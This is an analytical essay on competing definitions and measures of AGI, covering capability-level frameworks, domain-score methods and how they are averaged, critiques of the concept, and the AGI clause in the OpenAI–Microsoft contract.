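Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind reject that approach. After reviewing nine earlier definitions, they concluded that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, not how it does it. They dropped the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it mostly shows how easily people are fooled. They also dropped consciousness as a criterion because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. They thought a system should qualify once it has demonstrated the required abilities, even if it isn't deployed, since laws or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use.

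They rate systems on performance and on generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI", and a system is either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems and definitions placed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023; the definition of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig |
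| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Legg's definition, and most other older ones |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | OpenAI's charter definition, which concerns economically valuable work |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Artificial superintelligence |

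The differences in the last column explain much of the public argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could discuss almost anything and attempt almost any kind of task. Someone using the definition in OpenAI's charter could disagree while accepting the same facts about the models, because the two definitions are three levels apart.

The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are fluent and literate in English. This makes "competent" a much higher standard than it sounds. The median accountant is competent at accounting but can't translate Finnish or set up a chemistry experiment. A competent AGI would have to match the median practitioner at most such tasks, a breadth no human has ever had.

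The scheme also doesn't specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. A rating depends on performance over "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues expect a future benchmark to require a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. If a system reached the skilled median on 600 of 1,000 tasks, it would have passed most of them but still failed 400 that ordinary practitioners can do. Todd's judgement that current systems are "emerging" but not "competent" depends on which tasks are included and what percentage is required.

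Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality instead of two. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as something a system either has or lacks. The five degrees depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are, so they would at least separate a model that can do 600 of the 1,000 tasks from one that can do 950.

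Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but the people who deploy them can choose to allow less. A system could therefore be AGI if it did everything a skilled adult can do, but only when asked. Goertzel and Pennachin's book, by contrast, made autonomous self-control part of the definition. Morris and colleagues require a system to be able to learn new skills and ask for help when it needs to, but not to have a body. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition they review, included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his five tests.

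In March 2026 another Google DeepMind group, Burnell and colleagues, tried to supply the missing list of tasks. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then calculate what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The people would not need to be skilled at the task, which makes the comparison easier for the machine than the one in 2023.

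The framework has no total score, and Burnell and colleagues do not say which profile would amount to AGI. They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken alone, but few people are above the median on all ten. Suppose a person's score on faculty i, measured from the median, is G + Sᵢ, where G is a general component shared by all ten faculties and Sᵢ is specific to one. If G and the Sᵢ are drawn independently from the same bell curve, any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on every faculty only if −G is smaller than all ten of the Sᵢ. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, each of these eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/11, or about 9%. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be 1 in 1,024. People's abilities are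 uneven too, so a definition that required an above-median score on every faculty would exclude most people.

So far the profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say good tests exist for some faculties, but there are large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In a Google post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

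### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives real AI systems numerical scores. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this definition specific, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing which mental abilities tend to vary together across a century of test results. One co-author, Kevin McGrew, is a leading researcher on the theory and is not the McGrew who worked at OpenAI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at their ten domains by taking the sixteen broad abilities Kevin McGrew had listed and leaving out the six that are physical or sensory.

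Each domain is worth 10 points, and AGI requires all 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
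| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the test questions are easy for people. To test memory storage, a grader might ask the system what was on the grocery list from an earlier conversation, or who it met yesterday. One reasoning test, adapted from a standard card-sorting task, requires the system to work out an unstated rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no credit on this test. Both models also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts.

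These scores are old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the table predates every model of 2026, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on it. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They deliberately published task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone could test a newer model. But two graders may reach different totals, and neither 27% nor 57% comes with a margin of error.

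The human standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything they test, and that a college degree would not be enough. The examples include calculus, the geometry of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the pose of figures in ancient Greek sculpture, so most graduates would presumably lose points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with a precise reference group and population norms, whereas Burnell and colleagues complain that existing measures, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. The complaint seems fair, because although psychologists have norms for the original human tests, the published scores cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

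The total also depends on how one combines the domains. Consider a system with a perfect score in nine domains and none at all in memory storage. It can answer any question an educated person can, but each morning it has forgotten everything it learned the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean:

(9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.90

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

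(1⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

So the same system is either 90% of the way to AGI or nowhere. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, and the geometric mean does not allow anything to make up for a zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against that kind of compensation. In people, it points out, an extreme deficiency in one domain usually causes serious impairment, so general intelligence should mean adequacy in all of them. It therefore compares models over a range of means, which one can write as

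Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s's are the domain scores as fractions. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p shrinks towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean. Applying it to the published scores gives these results:

| System | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = ½ | Geometric mean (p → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine perfect domains, no memory storage | 90% | 81% | 0% |
| The same system with 1 point out of 10 for storage | 91% | 87% | 79% |
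| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 1 point out of 10 for storage | 58% | 54% | 49% |

The geometric mean also has a serious fault. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0% because each has a zero on at least one ability, yet a single point for storage would lift GPT-5 to 49%. That point might depend on whether a grader is lenient enough to accept one remembered grocery list. The intermediate means are less erratic, but psychology gives no basis for choosing the value of p.

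Other proposals change the weights or drop the average. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of its score for generality because it holds that human thought depends heavily on having a body. A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no body would therefore score 50%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of tests and sets a minimum for each family, so strong results in mathematics cannot make up for very poor memory. It also applies the term "AGI" only to systems that keep improving themselves without help, which few other definitions require.

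Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They describe their equal weights as one of many possible configurations, chosen to reward breadth. They also note that a system could score 90% with no memory storage, and say it would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but that comparison fits using the lowest ability score as the total better than it fits adding the scores together.

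The choice of mean affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, so anyone who reads 57% as "more than halfway" is relying on an arbitrary formula. It makes no difference to whether AGI has arrived, because every one of these means reaches 100% only when all ten domains do.

A more important disagreement is over what counts as having a memory. Developers often give a model a very long context window, or software that searches its old notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability, and argue that they break down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its developers have built in. They admit that this is a little like saying a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. A model that looked up yesterday's conversation in a file might score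 well on memory under the rules of Burnell and colleagues, while Hendrycks and colleagues might still consider the ability missing.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition does not specify whether a system may wait for instructions. A model that solves every problem it is given but never starts a task on its own might or might not qualify.

### Is AGI a useful concept?

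Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. He supported this view with a calculation in a public exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A yes-or-no question about what the eye sees assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible questions. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections storing 32 bits each can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, so the brain can answer only a vanishingly small share of these questions.

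The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those questions are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern. Nobody would want to learn them, and no brain or computer of feasible size could learn them. LeCun's count gives them the same weight as recognising a face. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem by giving almost no weight to anything that lacks a short description. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. Goertzel had conceded years earlier that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, although some are more general than others. LeCun's argument is a good reason to say "human-level" when that is what we mean, but it doesn't otherwise weaken definitions based on human abilities.

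Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that reaching AGI would not mark any sudden change in the world. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because its effects were immediate and unmistakable, but a new AI system affects the economy only as businesses, regulators and workers adapt to it, which can take decades. They add that we can check whether a system meets a definition based on abilities on the day it is released, but learn little about the consequences by doing so, while we can apply a definition based on consequences only in hindsight.

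Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that their score does not directly predict automation. The argument is weaker against a definition that requires a system to learn a job by itself, because such a system would do some of the adapting that its users do now. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that laws and institutions would still slow its adoption. Either way, they are disputing how much AGI would matter, and AGI could arrive without being a milestone in their sense.

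In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal. They collect definitions that differ enormously. Marcus asks for reliability comparable to a person's, while another definition requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. They argue that a shared word creates an illusion of consensus and lets researchers put off saying what a system is for and whom it should benefit. They want several specific goals instead. This is good advice for planning research, and the arguments over GPT-5's score support their point about false consensus. But a poor goal can still be reached, so their argument doesn't show that it is false or meaningless to say that AGI has arrived.

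A more serious objection would be that the term is too vague for the claim to be true or false. The usual reply is that vague words can have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. A pocket calculator is not AGI on any definition that requires breadth. A machine that could learn any job a person can, as quickly and without supervision, would satisfy most definitions. Morris and colleagues explain that a system can be shown not to be AGI by finding things that people can typically do and it can't do adequately, such as remembering the previous day's conversation in the case of GPT-5.

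The comparison with baldness is limited because baldness depends on hair alone, so people disagree only about where to draw the line. With AGI, they also disagree about whether to count breadth, skill, learning, autonomy or a body. A system that is superhuman in mathematics but has no lasting memory is strong on one criterion and weak on another, so it can't be placed on a single scale. A system may still qualify under every reasonable definition, under none, or under only some. In the first two cases, people can speak of AGI without further explanation, but in the third, the claim is incomplete until somebody names the definition. Musser puts the systems of September 2026 in the third group, since by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago and by others essential faculties are still missing.

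| Definition | Breadth required | Level required | Learning required? | Autonomy required? | Body required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Almost any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | Matches or exceeds the human brain | Yes, general knowledge | Not stated | Not stated |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book | Varied complex problems in varied contexts | None stated | Yes, problems unknown at its creation | Yes | Not stated |
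| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Every computable environment, with simple ones counting most | No threshold | Only where it brings more reward | Yes, the agent chooses every action | No |
| Chollet, 2019 | A stated range of tasks | No threshold | Yes, its efficiency is the measure | No | No |
| Marcus, as reviewed by Morris and colleagues | Flexible and general | Reliability comparable to a person's, or better | Implied by "flexible" | Not stated | Yes, for one of his five tests |
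| Morris and colleagues, "competent AGI" | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Yes, new skills | No, rated separately | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | Percentile among adults with secondary education; no threshold for AGI | Yes | Not stated | Unclear, since "generation" can include movement |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Full marks in every domain | Yes, lasting memory | Unclear whether prompted answers are enough | No |

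## Definitions of AGI based on economic value

Defining AGI by the work a system can do avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what counts as memory. If a system does a company's accounts correctly, it doesn't matter whether it remembered last month's figures or looked them up in a file. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known definition of this kind, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

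The charter contains no test for this and no provision for a judge. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could fit that wording and still be unable to do a job, for instance if it gave brilliant answers but needed a person to think of every question.

### What the charter leaves open

"Highly autonomous" could describe a system that does an afternoon's bookkeeping on request, with an accountant checking the result. It could also describe one that runs the accounts for a year and notices, unprompted, that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice. If McGrew is right that each extra nine of reliability takes another year or two, the two systems could arrive several years apart.

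The charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so it isn't clear that any single machine has to be general. A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one kind of work, might together meet the charter's definition, although Goertzel and his co-editor chose the term AGI to exclude such programs.

"Outperform" might refer to quality, speed or cost. Many customers would choose a translation program that is slightly worse than a professional translator but costs a hundredth as much. "Humans" might mean the average person in the occupation or the best one. Morris and colleagues put the charter's definition at their 99th-percentile level, but the charter gives no percentile. The comparison also depends on which tools the people may use. If a human bookkeeper can use last year's AI model, the standard rises as models improve.

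Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the further problem of whether anyone can measure this without putting the system to work, especially if laws or ethical concerns slow its use. Tests built from paid tasks, such as OpenAI's GDPval, are one attempt to measure it without deployment. Even with a perfect test of every task, we would still have to decide what "most" means.

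### The same system in a small economy

Imagine a town with five kinds of paid work and an AI system that is better than people at three of them.

| Work | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Total weekly wages | Is the system better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions | 350 | $16 | $5,600 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 120 | $25 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Translation | 80 | $30 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Nursing | 300 | $40 | $12,000 | No |
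| Managing staff | 150 | $60 | $9,000 | No |

Whether this system is AGI depends on the unit of measurement.

| Measure | Share of work the system does better | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3 of 5, or 60% | Yes |
| Hours | 550 of 1,000, or 55% | Yes |
| Wages | $11,000 of $32,000, or 34% | No |
| Wages, leaving out nursing as physical work | $11,000 of $20,000, or 55% | Yes |

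Counting tasks is the least reliable measure because the result depends on how finely we divide the work. If we split nursing into giving medicines, dressing wounds and moving patients, the system is better at only three tasks out of seven, so it fails. Wages seem closest to what "economically valuable" means, but they leave out unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a child at home, even though a nanny's wages for the same work would count.

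Wages also change once the system is in use. Suppose it takes over all three of its tasks, and competition cuts the price of what used to be an hour's work to $1. The 550 hours are now worth $550 a week. Without nursing, the system's share of the town's economic value falls from 55% to about 6%, although it is just as capable as before and is doing more work. We could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, but then we would have no wages for kinds of work that began later.

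According to Reuters, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10%. At that rate, it would double in about seven years. This benchmark is easier to check than the charter's definition, but we could check it only after the growth had happened. A machine able to do every job would also fail the test if governments barred it from most of them.

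### A contract that depended on AGI

Before any investor was involved in defining AGI, OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No payment depended on this promise, but billions of dollars later came to depend on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

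Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, described a plan to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore end once AGI was reached. Reuters thinks Microsoft probably found this easy to concede because AGI was still an abstract idea.

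The companies did not publish their contractual test for AGI, so outsiders know about it only from press reports. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report and adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. If so, the profit threshold supplemented something like the charter's definition rather than replacing it.

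The $100 billion threshold makes little sense as a measure of intelligence. A machine that could do every job might earn its owners no profit if competition forced them to sell its services at cost, and a company could make $100 billion from one very successful narrow product. But the threshold does make sense as protection for an investor, because OpenAI could not have cut Microsoft off until its technology could earn enough for the company to pay everything it owed.

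Evidence from a 2026 trial in Oakland makes the figure more plausible. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo that gave a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. The target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI threshold was linked to this target, it would also have doubled in just under four years, even without inflation, so a system that qualified in 2025 might not have qualified in 2029.

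By August 2025, Microsoft was reportedly trying to remove the clause and had considered leaving the negotiations. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, explains that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's nonprofit board would have restricted Microsoft's access to later technology. She also mentions a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI.

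Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms on 28 October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which Reuters puts at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, so it now had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI.

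According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, neither company had named the panel's members, given the criteria for its decision or said what they meant by AGI. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and several news outlets inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause was no longer in effect. The other published terms support that inference.

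| | Earlier terms, from press reports | October 2025, from the companies | April 2026, from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | No decision needed |
| Test | Includes the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not published | None mentioned |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Restricted after AGI | Until 2032, exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
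| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Not clear | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |

AGI may still appear in another of OpenAI's contracts. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, with $35 billion to come later. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cites a report by The Information, published during the negotiations, that the later payment could depend on a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. The final filing confirms that a listing would require Amazon to pay. It also mentions a second trigger, but the companies redacted its definition, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works*.

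GeekWire takes Altman's comment to CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", as a sign that this trigger is not AGI. The comment does not quite rule out AGI as the trigger, since it is about deals that stop when AGI is reached, not payments that start then.

### What Altman has said about the term

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", a version of the sufficiency claim. By June he was playing down the word, telling a conference held by the data company Snowflake that the question of what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", because people define it differently and even one person's definition often varies (AI Magazine, 2025). He said in the same talk that whether people declare AGI in 2026 or 2028 matters much less than the technology's smooth exponential progress (AI Magazine, 2025).

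Altman's best-known remark about AGI, that it is "not a super useful term", comes from an interview on CNBC's *Squawk Box* in early August 2025. When the interviewer asked whether GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, brought the world any closer to AGI, Altman objected that different companies were using different definitions (CNBC article, reposted by Newsio, 2025).

Altman kept using the term. Reuters reports that he said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of an item from The Verge, quotes a Forbes profile in which he said OpenAI had basically built AGI or was very close to it. A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs but probably no big one. He thus withdrew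 the claim that AGI had arrived but kept a view close to McGrew's, that the fundamentals are in place.

### Commercial interest or an unworkable clause

Critics conclude from this history that companies use the word AGI to suit their commercial interests. The Decoder calls it a bargaining chip and a label the companies could apply or withdraw. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* also objects that the decision rested with the companies that had the most money at stake.

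The reported profit threshold is the best evidence for this view, since the figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from a theory of intelligence. The debate Wired reported is more troubling because it suggests the contract could have discouraged OpenAI from publishing research on how to measure AI. Nadella's demanding growth test also suited Microsoft, which stood to lose rights and income once AGI arrived.

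Altman's behaviour is harder to explain this way. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI under both the old terms and those of October 2025, yet he was calling the word "AGI" unhelpful while the companies were renegotiating. Nothing in the companies' later statements suggests that OpenAI ever asked the panel for a decision. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that avoiding the word helps OpenAI avoid regulation, and compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Tegmark may be right about the motive, but if using the word and avoiding it both count as signs of self-interest, nothing OpenAI does could be evidence against that explanation.

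A simpler explanation is that AGI was too vague for a contract. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments but risk having to pay out after a disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their agreement covered. Payouts on these bonds now more often depend on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. In company mergers, payments for an experimental drug usually depend on whether the US regulator approves it by a certain date. The April 2026 terms are similar, because anyone with access to OpenAI's accounts can work out what it owes from those accounts and the date.

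The clause had been vague from the beginning, so its vagueness does not explain why OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated when they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that they did so because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared this would breach their contract. The companies themselves cited only simplicity and predictability. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the change suited OpenAI's preparations for a stock-market listing and freed Microsoft from depending on an abstract definition that would be hard to prove.

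The companies therefore probably reopened the agreement in 2026 for commercial reasons, and they replaced the term AGI with dates and a cap, instead of defining it better, because it is vague. The critics are right about the contract, but the history gives less support to their broader charge that OpenAI keeps redefining AGI to suit itself. Willison found that the charter's wording had stayed the same since at least March 2019, through every change in the contract. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from Altman give AGI less prominence, but that is not a change to its definition.

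Under the published terms, Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 could no longer change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. The company still had other reasons to want people to believe him, including the possible stock-market listing.

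## The arguments that AGI has already arrived

Nearly all arguments that AGI has arrived have the same form, even when the speaker leaves part of it out:

1. Any system with property D is AGI.
2. This system has property D.
3. Therefore this system is AGI.

The argument is valid whatever D stands for, so a critic has to reject the definition in the first step or dispute the evidence for the second. Critics often don't say which they are doing, and some of the most widely reported claims that AGI has arrived don't specify D.

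### Generality that came with language

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the case early, in their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They defined AGI by its generality, whatever its level of skill. Their evidence was that language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas explained to Musser why he thinks this ability came with language. Developers train a language model on a single task, as they do a chess program, but predicting the next word of a text requires knowing about the text's subject. To finish a sentence about a glass falling onto a stone floor, a model needs to know something about glass as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", adapting a term from computer science for a problem whose solution would also solve a class of other problems.

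Musser points out that language doesn't work this way in people. Brain damage can take away a person's language but leave them able to do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because nothing cleanly separates their linguistic ability from their reasoning. He adds that they can use other software for tasks they do poorly.

The medical evidence shows that people can think without language, but Agüera y Arcas's argument needs only the reverse, that a machine gains broad ability by mastering language. Fluency without much reasoning would be better evidence against him, and the models of 2023 provided some. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 6 points out of 10 for reading and writing but none for on-the-spot reasoning. He can accept that result, since he treats skill as separate from generality. His claim is defensible but modest, and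 it doesn't show whether a machine can hold down a job.

Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, defended a stronger version in *Nature* in February 2026. They required breadth and competence across many fields, but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a human way of thinking, because no person would pass such a test. This is a good answer to critics who treat each mistake a model makes as proof that it isn't intelligent, but it is less convincing against critics who care about learning. An accountant who can't translate Finnish could take lessons, whereas a released model's weights ordinarily don't change.

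Joscha Bach, who also objects to how much text language models have to read, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't use vast amounts of computing power on even the simplest query. But he expects such a system to learn and reason "much better than us". By that standard humans aren't generally intelligent either, so Bach is describing something beyond the human level that most definitions of AGI require.

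### The ability to figure things out

In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at Sequoia Capital, the venture capital firm that had interviewed McGrew, published *2026: This is AGI*. They define AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and say this takes three ingredients: knowledge from pre-training, reasoning from extra computation when the model is used, and iteration from long-horizon agents, which act, look at the result and try again over many steps. They date the first ingredient to ChatGPT in 2022 and the second to o1 in late 2024. They wrote that the third had arrived in the previous few weeks, when Claude Code and other coding agents crossed a threshold.

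Their essay is the closest anyone has come to claiming that the pillars add up to AGI today. Its list differs slightly from the one people attribute to McGrew, with agents as the third item instead of post-training. They credit agents' progress to reinforcement learning in the laboratories and to harnesses built by the companies that use the models. The ingredients had changed again by the firm's annual conference in April. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* lists Sonya Huang's three as models, tools and harnesses.

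As evidence, they describe a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent finds hundreds of LinkedIn profiles, but job titles don't show who is good at the work, so it looks for conference talks instead. It finds more than 50 speakers, about a dozen of whom have a real following on Twitter. Three of those have been posting less lately, which the agent takes as a possible sign that they are unhappy at work. One of the three has just changed jobs and another has founded a company, so the agent drafts an email to the third. The search takes 31 minutes.

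This example illustrates well what people mean by working something out, but it ends before anyone can tell whether the agent was right. The woman may have been posting less because she was on holiday. Grady and Sonya Huang don't report whether she replied or whether she could do the job, both of which a recruiter's employer would want to know.

Grady and Sonya Huang acknowledge that agents still invent facts, lose track of context and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction. They estimated that agents could work reliably for about half an hour, and predicted when this would reach a full day using a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months at their assumed rate of seven months per doubling. By their figures, a system that was "functionally AGI" in January 2026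 would not work reliably for a full working day until 2028.

How serious this is depends on which things a system must figure out, and how often. If a few half-hour tasks are enough, the claim is true but weaker than the title suggests. If the system must handle most of a professional's work in a week, their own estimate is evidence against the claim. They admit that the definition is imprecise and say that, as investors, they care about practical results. They also offer a more precise test, whether you can hire an agent, but they write both that this will be possible "soon" and that people can already do it.

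An interviewer at the April conference asked Greg Brockman whether he agreed that AGI was functionally here. According to a transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he answered that OpenAI had a formal definition but everyone had their own intuitions, and that in his view "we're about 80% of the way there".

### Jensen Huang's two announcements

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has used at least two definitions of AGI. Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) reports that in 2023 he defined it as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and that he expected such software within five years.

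In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether AGI might arrive in the next five to twenty years, defining it as AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang said. According to R&D World, he had in mind an agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which is briefly popular and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

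Huang had therefore dropped part of the definition while answering the question. Growing and running a company means making decisions for years and living with the results, and his example needs only a successful launch. One success might not even show much skill. Suppose a million agents each launch an app, and every app has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a sensation, regardless of who made it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

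1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

We would need to know how many of the agents failed before we could say they were good at business. His 2023 definition would have given him a better case, since by March 2026 AI systems had done well on many tests designed for people.

Fortune (2026) responded to Huang's remark by citing the 57% score that Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5. The score was useful because it came from an attempt to measure AGI, but GPT-5 was already seven months old, and Huang was talking about the agents of 2026.

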